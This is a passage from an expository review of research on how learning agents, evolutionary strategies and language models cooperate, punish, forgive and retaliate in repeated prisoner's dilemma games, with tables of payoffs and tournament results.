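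Agents can also punish cooperators. If an agent expects to be fined f with probability p for defecting and q for cooperating, the fine makes cooperating more attractive by f(p − q). With a fine of 3 and probabilities of 50% and 10%, this advantage is 1.2. If agents punish everyone equally often, the advantage is zero, and they reduce their own payoffs to impose fines that deter nobody. Competition for partners may encourage unjust punishment because agents can use it to weaken their rivals.

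Agents that write their own rules may not suggest costly punishment. In *Internal vs. External*, groups of language-model agents deliberated about rules in 30 runs and never proposed it. They did propose penalties, but ones that the simulation or an overseer would impose.

### Learning to punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, tested whether learning agents would solve these problems. Populations of five agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times. Each agent had separate deep Q-networks for playing, punishing and, in some versions, choosing a partner by reputation.

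After every round, agents decided whether to punish their own partner, a player in someone else's game, or both. The researchers tried two payment schemes:

| Decision | Punisher's payoff | Target's payoff | Punisher's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish a defector, costly scheme | −3 | −3 | +2 |
| Punish a defector, paid scheme | +2 | −3 | +2 |
| Punish a cooperator, either scheme | −10 | −3 | −3 |

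Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1, and defecting lowered it by 1.

Under the costly scheme, no population learned to punish and all ended in defection, even when agents could choose their partners. An earlier version of the study, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, had suggested that a good reputation could motivate agents to punish. But it tested only the paid scheme, so it couldn't show whether reputation would motivate them.

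The costly scheme may have been an especially hard test. The punishment network's only inputs were the two players' last moves, so it would have had difficulty learning the link between a fine and being chosen as a partner later. But adding reputations to the inputs made cooperation worse.

When punishing a defector brought a profit, all the populations learned to cooperate:

| Who could punish | Cooperation at the end | Unjust punishment | Total payoff at the end |
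|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Lowest | Common early, then disappeared | Highest |
| Bystander | Higher | Less common early, but persisted | Lower |
| Both | Highest, and reached fastest | Persisted | Lowest |

With direct punishment and partner choice, about 10% of the population remained defectors. The most cooperative populations did not earn the most points, because they kept punishing cooperators. Each unjust fine reduced the two agents' combined score by 13 points, while a just fine under the paid scheme reduced it by only 1.

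At first, victims often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. After about 140 episodes they began to punish defectors more. By about episode 350 they had learned to punish only defectors, and cooperation began to rise quickly. The punishment networks chose at random at least 20% of the time during training, so the result that victims punished only defectors probably leaves out exploratory moves. Once most agents cooperated, few profitable targets were left and punishment became rare, which gave the remaining defectors less reason to change.

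Partner choice further increased cooperation under direct punishment and dampened cycles of defection and punishment, but it slightly slowed learning under bystander punishment. Agents learned to choose cooperators in nearly all cases, but showed no general preference for agents that punished.

The scheme that rewards punishers is close to a bounty on defectors. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare it to letting punishers take a wrongdoer's property, but the target loses 3 while the punisher receives 12, so most of the reward has to come from somewhere other than the target. Their experiment therefore shows that agents will enforce a rule if a designer labels the offenders and rewards enforcement, but not that self-interested agents will enforce it when doing so lowers their own reward.

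The size of the fine also affects cooperation. *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) studies groups of reinforcement learners where cooperators sometimes give up some of their own payoff to punish. As the fine increases, cooperation can change gradually or jump, depending on how much the punisher gives up.

### Making punishment automatic

A designer can also take the decision to punish away from the agent. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* that simply giving independent learners a punishment action often fails. They also object to rewarding agents for punishing. In a grid game where agents collect coins, two agents given an artificial reward for punishing ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

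In APC, each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. If the other agent takes an action that the network rates as more harmful than average, a formula fines that agent and charges the punisher. The fine grows with the predicted harm, and further fines become less likely if earlier ones haven't reduced defection.

In a public goods game with five players, a player who contributes 1 token gets 0.6 back, a net loss of 0.4. If the other four each fine a defector more than 0.1, contributing becomes the better choice. In simulations, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 worked only when it cost the punisher 0.4 or less.

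Replacing the trained network that targeted punishments with a random one reduced the agents' total reward in the coin game from 24.6 to almost zero, so accurate targeting was essential. Keeping the probability of punishment at 100% made hardly any difference when APC agents trained together, because they soon stopped defecting. Adjusting the probability saved money only against opponents that didn't respond to fines.

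APC avoids second-order free-riding because its agents can't choose whether to punish. An agent that could turn off the punishment formula would avoid the losses from punishing while others continued to enforce cooperation. APC also defines defection by whether an action hurts the agent judging it, even though the action may be a fair response to what that agent did.

### Leaving instead of fighting

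Leaving a defector is a milder form of grudge. The victim doesn't give up any of its own payoff to harm the defector, which can still play with others but loses a cooperative partner.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove when this is enough to make cooperation grow. Their agents have no memory of past moves and adjust only their overall chance of cooperating. As the first section showed, such agents always learn to defect when they can't leave their partners. In this paper, a rule called Out-for-Tat keeps a pair together only if both agents cooperated. Otherwise, each gets a new partner at random from the whole population.

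Suppose half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%. If you defect, your next partner is a random agent, who cooperates with probability 0.5. If you cooperate, you keep your partner if it also cooperated, and get a random one otherwise. A partner you keep is probably from the cooperative half, so cooperating raises the overall probability that your next partner cooperates to 0.66. The increase of 0.16 equals the variance of the cooperation rates in the population.

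In a match of two rounds, cooperating costs c each time, and keeping a better partner brings a future benefit of b times the variance. Cooperation therefore grows on average if

b × variance > 2c.

If everyone cooperates equally often, the variance in cooperation rates is zero and a new partner is no worse than the old one, so agents learn to defect. The variance can't exceed 0.25, so in two-round matches b must be more than 8c for agents to learn to cooperate. The paper gives a weaker condition, b > 4c, but its formula implies b > 8c. Longer matches make the requirement easier to meet.

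The reverse rule, which keeps a pair together only if both defected, works equally well over two rounds. It traps defectors with each other and lets cooperators find better partners. Always staying and always switching both lead to defection, because an agent's move then doesn't affect whom it meets next.

In simulations with 1,000 agents, b = 3 and c = 0.1, both successful rules produced one cluster of cooperators and another of defectors. The required variance was 0.067, but the population's initial variance was only 0.05, so random variation in what agents learned probably supplied the rest. Even when every agent started at 50%, a cooperative cluster formed if the learning rate was high enough to make the agents differ.

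### Learning whom to choose

Agents can also learn when to leave a partner. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), each agent sees everyone's recent moves, picks a partner and then plays the dilemma. It receives no reward for the choice itself, and the chosen agent can't refuse.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) tested how much information this requires. Thirty Q-learners used a neural network to choose partners and a table to decide how to play. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent remembered only the last move it had seen from each of the others.

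When agents knew only how others had treated them, exploitation dominated. Adding one random observer per game raised mutual cooperation above 90%. With observers, agents also chose an average of 4.26 different partners per episode, up from 1.5.

Partner choice initially helped defectors too. Until about episode 12,500, exploitation was roughly as common as mutual cooperation, because defectors had learned to pick agents that always cooperate, which couldn't refuse to play. Cooperation took over only when tit-for-tat spread, so here partner choice worked with retaliation rather than replacing it.

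The exploration rate affected how quickly mutual cooperation emerged and the level it reached. Mutual cooperation started to rise sharply around episode 12,500 at a rate of 0.01 and around episode 25,000 at 0.005. At 0.05 it rose sooner but stayed below 80%, because more agents learned to cooperate unconditionally and the population became less able to resist defectors. Lower and higher learning rates had similar effects. In a population of 50, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer raised it above 90% again.

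Agents can protect themselves better if they can refuse to play. Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid and gave each agent two networks, one for choosing which of its four neighbours to play with and one for choosing its move. Two neighbours played only if both agreed. An agent had to make the same move against everyone it played, so it could punish a particular neighbour only by refusing to play with it.

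Early in training, pairs of cooperators met 77% of the time and pairs of defectors 45%. Almost all agents cooperated when the temptation payoff was 1.2 times the reward for mutual cooperation, but only 29% did at 1.26 times. Longer memory also helped. At a temptation of 1.22 times the reward, agents that remembered four rounds maintained cooperation, while cooperation fell to 19% among those that remembered one.

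Refusing defectors was easy in this setting because a cooperator earned 0 whether it met a defector or stayed away. The agents' training reward also took into account how well the other move was doing across the population, which independent agents wouldn't normally know.

### When the defection was a mistake

Suppose two players with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 have been cooperating, and one defects by accident. The table shows how much each player then loses compared with continued cooperation.

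| Response | Accuser's loss | Accused's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Defect once, and the accused accepts it | −2 (a gain) | 3 |
| Defect, and both then play tit-for-tat | 0.5 per round | 0.5 per round |
| Pay 1 to impose a fine of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave, when 90% of available partners cooperate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Leave, when 50% of available partners cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The rows for leaving assume that the other available partners always defect, and that each player keeps switching until it finds a cooperator.

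The accuser loses the fewest points by defecting back, if the accused accepts it. But if defecting back starts a tit-for-tat feud, each player loses about 250 points on average before the next mistake, assuming each makes a mistake once in a thousand moves. A fine avoids this because the players can keep cooperating while one of them pays it, although the accused may respond with a fine of its own.

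Sparing occasional offenders reduces these losses. *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators* found that simulated populations learned to punish persistent free-riders reliably and to be more lenient with less selfish agents when punishing moderately reduced the punisher's payoff. APC is less forgiving. It can keep fining rare mistakes because it treats a very low defection rate as a sign that fines are working.

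When good partners are easy to find, leaving a partner after a mistake does little harm, but the threat of leaving is also a weak deterrent. An agent that defects on a new partner every round earns an average of 1 + 4m points per round, where m is the share of available partners that cooperate. This exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation whenever m is above one half. The threat of leaving is therefore weakest in the most cooperative populations, unless strangers know about the agent's past.

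Two things can make it worse for a defector to leave its partner. Cooperative pairs stay together, so the agents looking for partners may be mostly defectors even when most of the population cooperates. Russell and colleagues leave this out by drawing each new partner from the whole population. Observers can also warn others, as they do in the model by Leung and colleagues. Those observers remember only the last move they saw, so an agent can clear its record with them by cooperating once in front of them, whether it defected by mistake or on purpose.

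## Why learned cooperation can break down

When every agent cooperates, agents that would punish a defector behave the same as agents that wouldn't and earn the same payoffs, so payoffs don't keep retaliation in the population. Retaliation can therefore disappear by chance, and the loss doesn't affect behavior until an agent defects.

### How retaliation fades

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes three strategies that models of repeated games often start with: always cooperate, tit-for-tat and always defect. Suppose two agents earn 3 each in a round when both cooperate and 1 each when both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner earns 0. The game continues with probability 0.9 after each round, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. Two agents that both open with cooperation earn an average of 30 each over a match. A defector earns 50 against an unconditional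 cooperator, 14 against a tit-for-tat player and 10 against another defector. Against a defector, tit-for-tat earns 9 and unconditional cooperation earns nothing.

The table shows four possible populations and the average payoff per match for each strategy. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more.

| Shares: tit-for-tat / always cooperate / always defect | Tit-for-tat earns | Always cooperate earns | Always defect earns |
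|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 19% / 1% | 29.8 | 29.7 | 20.8 |
| 40% / 59% / 1% | 29.8 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| 30% / 10% / 60% | 17.4 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| 3% / 1% / 96% | 9.8 | 1.2 | 10.5 |

In the first population, defectors do badly and disappear. Tit-for-tat earns only 0.09 more than unconditional cooperation, and the two earn the same once the defectors have gone, so their shares can drift. If tit-for-tat falls below about 56%, a rare defector earns more than 30 and defection spreads, as in the second row.

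Defectors do the most damage to the unconditional cooperators they exploit. In the third row, few unconditional cooperators are left, and tit-for-tat earns the most again. If everyone else defects, tit-for-tat needs only about 6% of the population to recover. Cooperation collapses for a long time only if tit-for-tat's share has fallen below that level, as in the last row.

Mistakes speed up the loss of retaliation. In a long match with rare errors, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points per round, while an unconditional cooperator earns almost 3 against tit-for-tat, so unconditional cooperators have an advantage until defectors arrive. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* traces the cycle in a population of 100. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors has a 1.3% chance of taking over, compared with 1% by luck alone. Unconditional cooperators then replace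 tit-for-tat, and defectors replace them.

### No strategy is permanently safe

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, selection removes any small group of players using other strategies. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy (one without randomness) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when future rounds matter enough. For any pure strategy, some mix of other strategies allows one of them to spread.

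Two strategies can together invade a population that plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, and suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies its partner. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat gets stuck in alternating retaliation and earns 23.7 in the matches above, while tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection and earns 27. Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats earn the same against each other, so tit-for-two-tats spreads as long as some suspicious players remain. But suspicious players earn 32 against tit-for-two-tats, more than the 30 from full cooperation, so the more forgiving population is easier to exploit.

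Lorens Imhof and Martin Nowak found that the changes can go on indefinitely. In their model, as *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* explains, each new mutant can have any strategy, however different from the current one, and takes over with a probability that depends on the payoffs and population size. Wolfe and Plotkin summarise the result for reactive strategies by saying that tit-for-tat leads to generous tit-for-tat, but the population keeps cycling between cooperation and defection. Wolfe and Plotkin's own gradient learners with unequal learning rates did recover from small disturbances, but those agents adjusted their strategies gradually, and no mutants arrived from elsewhere.

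The payoffs also affect whether cooperation lasts. *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* studies a family of conditional strategies that includes tit-for-tat. It finds that cooperation can become stable in long games if R + P exceeds S + T, and that the population otherwise oscillates. With the standard payoffs, R + P is 4 and S + T is 5, so the population oscillates. In the donation game the two sums are always equal, so it oscillates there too. To make stable cooperation possible while keeping the other standard payoffs, a designer would have to raise R above 4.

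### Retaliation without practice

Individual learners can also lose the ability to retaliate, or never acquire it, because they get no practice. A Q-learner whose partner never defects does not update its value estimates for responses to defection, even if they are wrong.

The same is true of agents that follow their payoff gradient. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents lost forgiveness much faster than reciprocity when they were among defectors. But their formulas imply that against a partner that cooperates in 99.9% of rounds, reciprocity changes 999 times as fast as forgiveness, so an agent that forgives too much would take a very long time to become less forgiving.

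An agent that no longer encounters defection keeps the same response to it unless something else changes that response, such as random noise in the updates. In a neural network, unlike in a table, training on one situation can also change the behaviour in others, because they share the same weights. A network that trains only on mutual cooperation could therefore become more forgiving of defection.

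Exploration gives a learner some practice in responding to defection, but it can teach the learner not to retaliate. If the only defections are accidents by tit-for-tat players, a patient learner does better to forgive them, since retaliating provokes further defections. To learn to retaliate, the learner needs to meet partners that keep defecting unless it does.

Some experiments fit this argument. Baker's agents learned reciprocity far more reliably when they also played past versions of themselves, and cooperation collapsed among the agents that Weis and colleagues trained without random players. But both changes affected how cooperation formed, so neither experiment separately tests whether agents lose a response they have already learned. A direct test would start with agents that already retaliate, continue their training with partners that never defect, and regularly measure how they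 respond to a staged defection. Running this test on both tabular agents and neural networks would show whether shared weights cause the loss.

### How random fluctuations can help

Randomness can also move agents out of defection. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied pairs of learners that remember one round. The learners use Expected SARSA, which is close to Q-learning but values the next situation by how the agent will play there, including its exploratory moves, rather than by its best move alone.

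They set R at 1 and P at 0. In one of their two games, T was 1.5 and S was −0.2. They first worked out when Pavlov is stable if each agent chooses at random in a share ε of rounds:

δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²].

Without exploration, Pavlov is stable only if the discount factor δ exceeds 0.5. At an exploration rate ε of 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.60, and at 0.3 it is 0.93. When ε is above about 0.33, Pavlov is not stable at any discount factor.

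The next experiment removed the noise from learning by giving each agent the exact average result of its current strategy. At best, 40% to 50% of the random starting points led to Pavlov, and only when the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. From the other starting points, the agents settled on always defect or grim trigger and stayed there.

The final simulations included noise again. Agents played a few thousand rounds with a fixed strategy, then updated it based on those rounds. Across 1,000 runs, the share of pairs playing Pavlov rose steadily to more than 80%. The shares playing always defect and grim trigger grew, then shrank.

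Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise dislodges pairs from Pavlov less easily than from the other two strategies. Suppose, for example, that in each period noise moves 4% of defecting pairs to Pavlov and 1% of Pavlov pairs to defection. Whatever the starting shares, the share playing Pavlov will settle at 80%, because at that point equal numbers of pairs move each way (1% of 80 equals 4% of 20). Individual pairs will still sometimes fall back into defection.

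This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the published curves show the share of runs at each strategy, not how often a given pair leaves Pavlov and returns. Noise would favour defection if defection were harder to leave than Pavlov. With the standard payoffs, Pavlov isn't stable, so agents can't reach lasting cooperation this way. Kasberger and colleagues found that more exploration increased cooperation in one game and nearly eliminated it in another, which also suggests that the payoffs determine whether noise helps or hurts cooperation.

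Noise can take many rounds to help agents cooperate. Cooperation became common after around 100,000 rounds when agents learned from large samples, and after around a million when they updated every round. Agents learned more slowly when they explored in 3% of rounds than when they explored at intermediate rates, and cooperation stayed low when they explored in 30%.

### Judging a partner's motives

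An agent might hold on to cooperation better if it responded to its partner's likely motives and not just to the last move. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed such an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It maximises

own payoff + B × partner's payoff,

where B is its current belief, between 0 and 1, that the partner follows this same rule. With several partners, it adds one such term for each.

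If helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, the agent helps whenever B, the probability it gives to its partner being a reciprocator, is above one third. Bob's B for Alice starts at 50%, so he begins by helping her. Suppose he gives a 25% chance that she is selfish and a 25% chance that she helps everyone, and that agents make the wrong move one time in twenty. If Alice refuses to help at the first opportunity, B falls to about 9% and Bob stops helping. But if Bob has just refused her by mistake, her refusal raises B to about 66%, because a reciprocator would refuse in return, while an agent that helps everyone would not.

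To judge this, Bob has to estimate what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. The researchers avoid this endless chain by giving both agents one shared estimate based on everything they have both seen. The shared estimate lets Bob tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, which image scoring can't do.

The designers built concern for others into this agent, but its evolutionary success depended only on the payoffs it received. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it competed with always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, Pavlov, extortion strategies and a rule called Forgiver. It became the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested. With it in the population, cooperation survived at higher error rates, in shorter games and at lower ratios of benefit to cost. It remained the most common strategy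 in cooperating populations when all deterministic memory-one strategies could compete.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also let it play games in which the costs, benefits and number of options changed every time. Over nine rounds, it outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of actions were errors. It was more sensitive to misperception when agents met only once and relied on observing others, and selfish agents won when at least 7.5% of observations were wrong. Two observers who see different things form different beliefs, but each assumes that the other saw the same thing.

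The Bayesian Reciprocator is still vulnerable to drift. Under the evolutionary process in these simulations, newcomers that earn the same payoff can replace it and make it easier for other strategies to invade, so the results are long-run population shares, not permanent outcomes. The agent is also slow to tell unconditional cooperators from its own kind, because both cooperate at first. It learns faster when it can see unconditional cooperators help agents known to be selfish.

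Its initial beliefs also cover every type of player in the tournament, an advantage that a real agent would lack. They would not include a partner that cooperates until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile.

### A strategy with two rounds of memory

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Q-learning to search for a more durable strategy. They trained 49 learners that remembered the last two rounds, both against each other and against 49 "mentors" with fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, Pavlov and two grudge-holding strategies. Matches lasted 20 rounds, and every player's first move was random.

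One resulting strategy, memory-two bilateral reciprocity or MTBR, follows three rules:

- If it cooperated in round 1 and its partner defected, it cooperates again in round 2.
- After two rounds of mutual defection, it cooperates.
- Otherwise it copies its partner's last move.

A permanent defector eventually gets payoffs of 5, 1 and 1 in every three rounds against MTBR, an average of 2.33 per round, so it would do better by cooperating.

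The training setup helped the learners find this strategy. Su and colleagues lowered the training payoff for mutual defection to 0.1, with R at 2 and T at 3, to make cooperation more attractive. They also gave a bonus to learners that scored at least as much as their partner. MTBR emerged more often when learners met mentors more often.

With the standard payoffs restored, MTBR then competed in a population of 7,500 against the seven mentor strategies and eight zero-determinant ones. It took over, and the average payoff reached 2.938, compared with 2.900 without it. When agents switched to a random strategy in 10% of updates, MTBR still made up about 77% of the population. It also won by a wide margin when 1% of moves were errors, but when 5% were errors, it shared the population with generous tit-for-tat.

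Random first moves explain much of this success. Two MTBR players reach full cooperation by round 3 and average 58.75 points per match over the four possible openings, or 2.94 per round. The random openings also protect MTBR from drift. An unconditional cooperator earns only 58.5 points per match against it, because MTBR sometimes opens with a defection and the cooperator can't take advantage of its forgiveness.

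Mistakes after round 2 do more damage. If one of two MTBR players defects by accident, each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do. Another mistake by either player restores cooperation. In a very long match with rare errors, they cooperate in about 75% of rounds, compared with 50% for tit-for-tat and at least 99% for generous tit-for-tat. Even in 20-round matches, an error rate of 1% would let an unconditional cooperator score roughly 58 against MTBR, while MTBR scores 57 against itself. Retaliation could then fade as before. The main evolutionary simulations included neither unconditional cooperators nor permanent defectors, so they did not test whether cooperation would collapse this way.

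Su and colleagues prove that, under a broad range of conditions, selection among fixed strategies can't favour replacing MTBR in large populations. But a patient agent that keeps learning against an MTBR partner would find, as with tit-for-tat, that it earns more by forgiving an accidental defection than by retaliating. Some other strategies with two rounds of memory avoid this problem. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) gives three that remain best replies to themselves while both players keep learning, even if both later learn with a longer memory.

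## How language-model agents play repeated games

When a language model plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program sends it the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far before each round, and the model replies with its next move. In the experiments below, the model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn about a partner only from the text it is given.

Most agents in the earlier sections started with random moves or arbitrary values, so their cooperation had to come from the game or from a bias that the designer added. Language models have already been trained on vast amounts of text, including accounts of Axelrod's tournaments and the success of tit-for-tat. When a model cooperates first and answers defection with defection, it may be recalling a strategy from that text. A recalled strategy can fail when the game differs from the textbook version. Recall also makes the effect of further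 training harder to measure, because a model that cooperates afterward may have cooperated just as much before.

### Telling recall from reasoning

Researchers change the payoffs, disguise the game as an everyday story or make the length of the match uncertain so that a memorised answer will fail. Some also ask the models to explain their moves.

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) combined several stories, including ones about business and the environment, with four games that rank the payoffs differently. GPT-4's choices depended mainly on the payoffs, but it distinguished only two kinds of game, cooperating in one and defecting in the other. GPT-3.5's choices depended much more on the story, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

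Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, to write complete strategies. In one version, the models first read a story with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, with no game-theoretic terms. Their strategies still resembled those of game theory. The disguise doesn't rule out recall, because a model can recognise the game behind the story. It was also partial, since the models saw the actual game when they turned their plans into strategies.

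A stricter test would use a game in which the familiar advice to cooperate is sometimes wrong. Suppose each round has a 40% chance of being the last, the payoffs are the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt states the partner's rule. Steady cooperation then has an expected total payoff of 7.5 against either grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Permanent defection against grim trigger yields only 6.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat, starting with defection, yields 7.8. A model that works from the payoffs should therefore cooperate with grim trigger and alternate against tit-for-tat, while one that only repeats the familiar advice would probably cooperate with both.

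### The defection that GPT-4 never forgave

GPT-4, released in 2023, is the clearest example in this research of an agent that doesn't forgive a defection. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had it play ten-round matches, calling the two moves F and J to avoid hinting at the right choice. When its partner was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection. It behaved the same way when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, or described the payoffs as dollars or coins instead of points.

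These moves look like grim trigger, but a selfish player would also make them to exploit a partner that never retaliates. With the standard payoffs, cooperating once and then defecting nine times would earn 45 points against this program, while tit-for-tat would earn 29. The model had also been told that the match would last ten rounds, which gives a selfish player a reason to defect throughout.

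Akata and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt to find out why GPT-4 didn't forgive a defection. When they told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it still defected in every round, so a failure to recognize that the partner had become cooperative doesn't explain its behavior. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3, when tit-for-tat would have.

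GPT-4 stopped punishing its partner for an earlier defection when one added sentence told it that the other player could make mistakes, although the partner's moves and the payoffs were the same. Forgiving this partner lowers GPT-4's own score, so the payoffs don't explain the change. People also forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes, and the model may have learned that norm from text.

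Other models from the same period were much more lenient. The survey describes 100-round games in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and seldom retaliated against partners that defected only occasionally.

### How models from different companies forgive

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In six of them, two language models competed with ten classic strategies, starting with two copies of each, or 24 players. Each tournament had five phases, and all the players met each other in every phase. Between phases, strategies with higher average payoffs gained copies and weaker ones lost them. Matches used the standard payoffs and ended at random, with a limit of 30 rounds. Before each move, the models received the chance that the match would end and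 up to 20 rounds of history.

In the seventh tournament, three models played against each other, against a random player, and against a "Bayesian" program that infers which of four simple strategies its partner is using. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The table gives each model's chance of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round. The last two columns show the average payoff per round that a partner would get in a long match if the model kept to these probabilities.

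| Model | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% | 2.86 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% | 2.96 | 1.94 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% | 2.94 | 3.06 |

Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o mini almost always return cooperation, so they look alike until somebody defects. After a defection, Gemini rarely goes back to cooperating. Claude forgives so readily that a permanent defector would score slightly higher against it than a permanent cooperator. GPT-4o mini forgives nearly half of all defections, but once it starts retaliating it usually continues, so other players still don't gain by defecting against it.

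The real models may be harder to exploit than these figures suggest. The probabilities are averages over different partners, and a model could be more likely to defect after 20 straight defections than after a single one.

Claude's forgiveness didn't obviously hurt it in this tournament, which had no permanent defector to exploit it. Each kind of player started with four copies. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three, while the random player disappeared. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each setting only once, so these final numbers are weak evidence about which model would usually win. The differences in forgiveness are based on many more decisions.

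A model's opponents also affect how forgiving it appears. In an earlier tournament with the same chance of ending, where most opponents played classic strategies, GPT-4o mini forgave only 16% of betrayals and Gemini forgave only 3%. When the researchers kept adding a random player to that tournament, the rates rose to 23% and 11%.

### What uncertain length and stated reasons reveal

Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match ends after each round to test whether models had simply memorised that tit-for-tat wins. If they had, they should play much the same way however long a match is likely to last. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves for the two newer models.

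| Chance of ending after each round | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 77 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88 | 87 | 96 |

When a game has a 75% chance of ending after each round, the next round has a weight of only 0.25. This is well below the 0.5 required to sustain cooperation even with grim trigger, so a selfish player should defect. Gemini defected and grew from two copies to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase.

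Gemini's change shows that it did more than repeat one strategy. But it could have combined two ideas from its training text, since books that praise tit-for-tat also explain that defection is the rational choice in a single game. GPT-4o mini seems to cooperate by default and hardly respond to the payoffs.

The models also wrote a short explanation before each move. Two other language models classified a tenth of these almost 32,000 explanations. Across all seven tournaments, which also included older models, Google's models mentioned the length of the match in about 95% of their explanations and OpenAI's in about 76%. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini mentioned it in only three of the ten explanations that both classifiers labelled the same way. In one explanation, it cited the 75% figure correctly, then chose to cooperate because doing so "could foster trust".

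Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasoning shapes their decisions, but the evidence is mixed. When the match had a 25% chance of ending after each round, Google's models cooperated in 63% of moves when their explanations mentioned the length of the match and in 82% when they didn't. With a 10% chance, the two rates were almost equal. These comparisons can't show whether the explanation caused the move or only accompanied it. Removing the explanation, or replacing it with a different one before the model chooses, would test that directly.

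### A tournament against 240 strategies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) pitted language-model agents against 240 classic strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pair met 20 times. The researchers report that the models did at least as well as the best classic strategies and were nice, provocable and generous, in line with Axelrod's advice.

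These results deserve little weight. The paper doesn't name the models. It claims in one place that they adapt to a change in the opponent's strategy faster than people and in another that they adapt more slowly. The comparison also involved only ten people.

The reported payoffs are also hard to believe. Agents facing a fixed strategy cooperated in 81.4% of their moves and had a payoff of 4.25. If that is an average per round, it is impossible with the standard payoffs. Even if the partner always cooperated, the agents could average only 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37.

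### Populations of strategies written in advance

A language model can choose its moves one at a time or write a whole strategy before the match. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, the models wrote strategies in plain language and GPT-4o translated them into computer programs. A designer can inspect such a program before using it, which is impossible when a model decides each move during the match.

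For each model and style of prompt, the researchers collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. They then simulated populations of 12 players, each with one of these three attitudes. In each 1,000-round match, a player used one strategy picked at random from those with its attitude. After all the players had played each other, the simulation replaced a random player with a copy of another. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. This continued until all the players had the same attitude.

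The table shows how many of 100 runs ended with only aggressive players. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. With self-critique, the model first criticised and rewrote its strategy.

| | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start, no noise | Same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start, no noise | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If payoffs made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
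| GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-4o with self-critique | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with self-critique | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |

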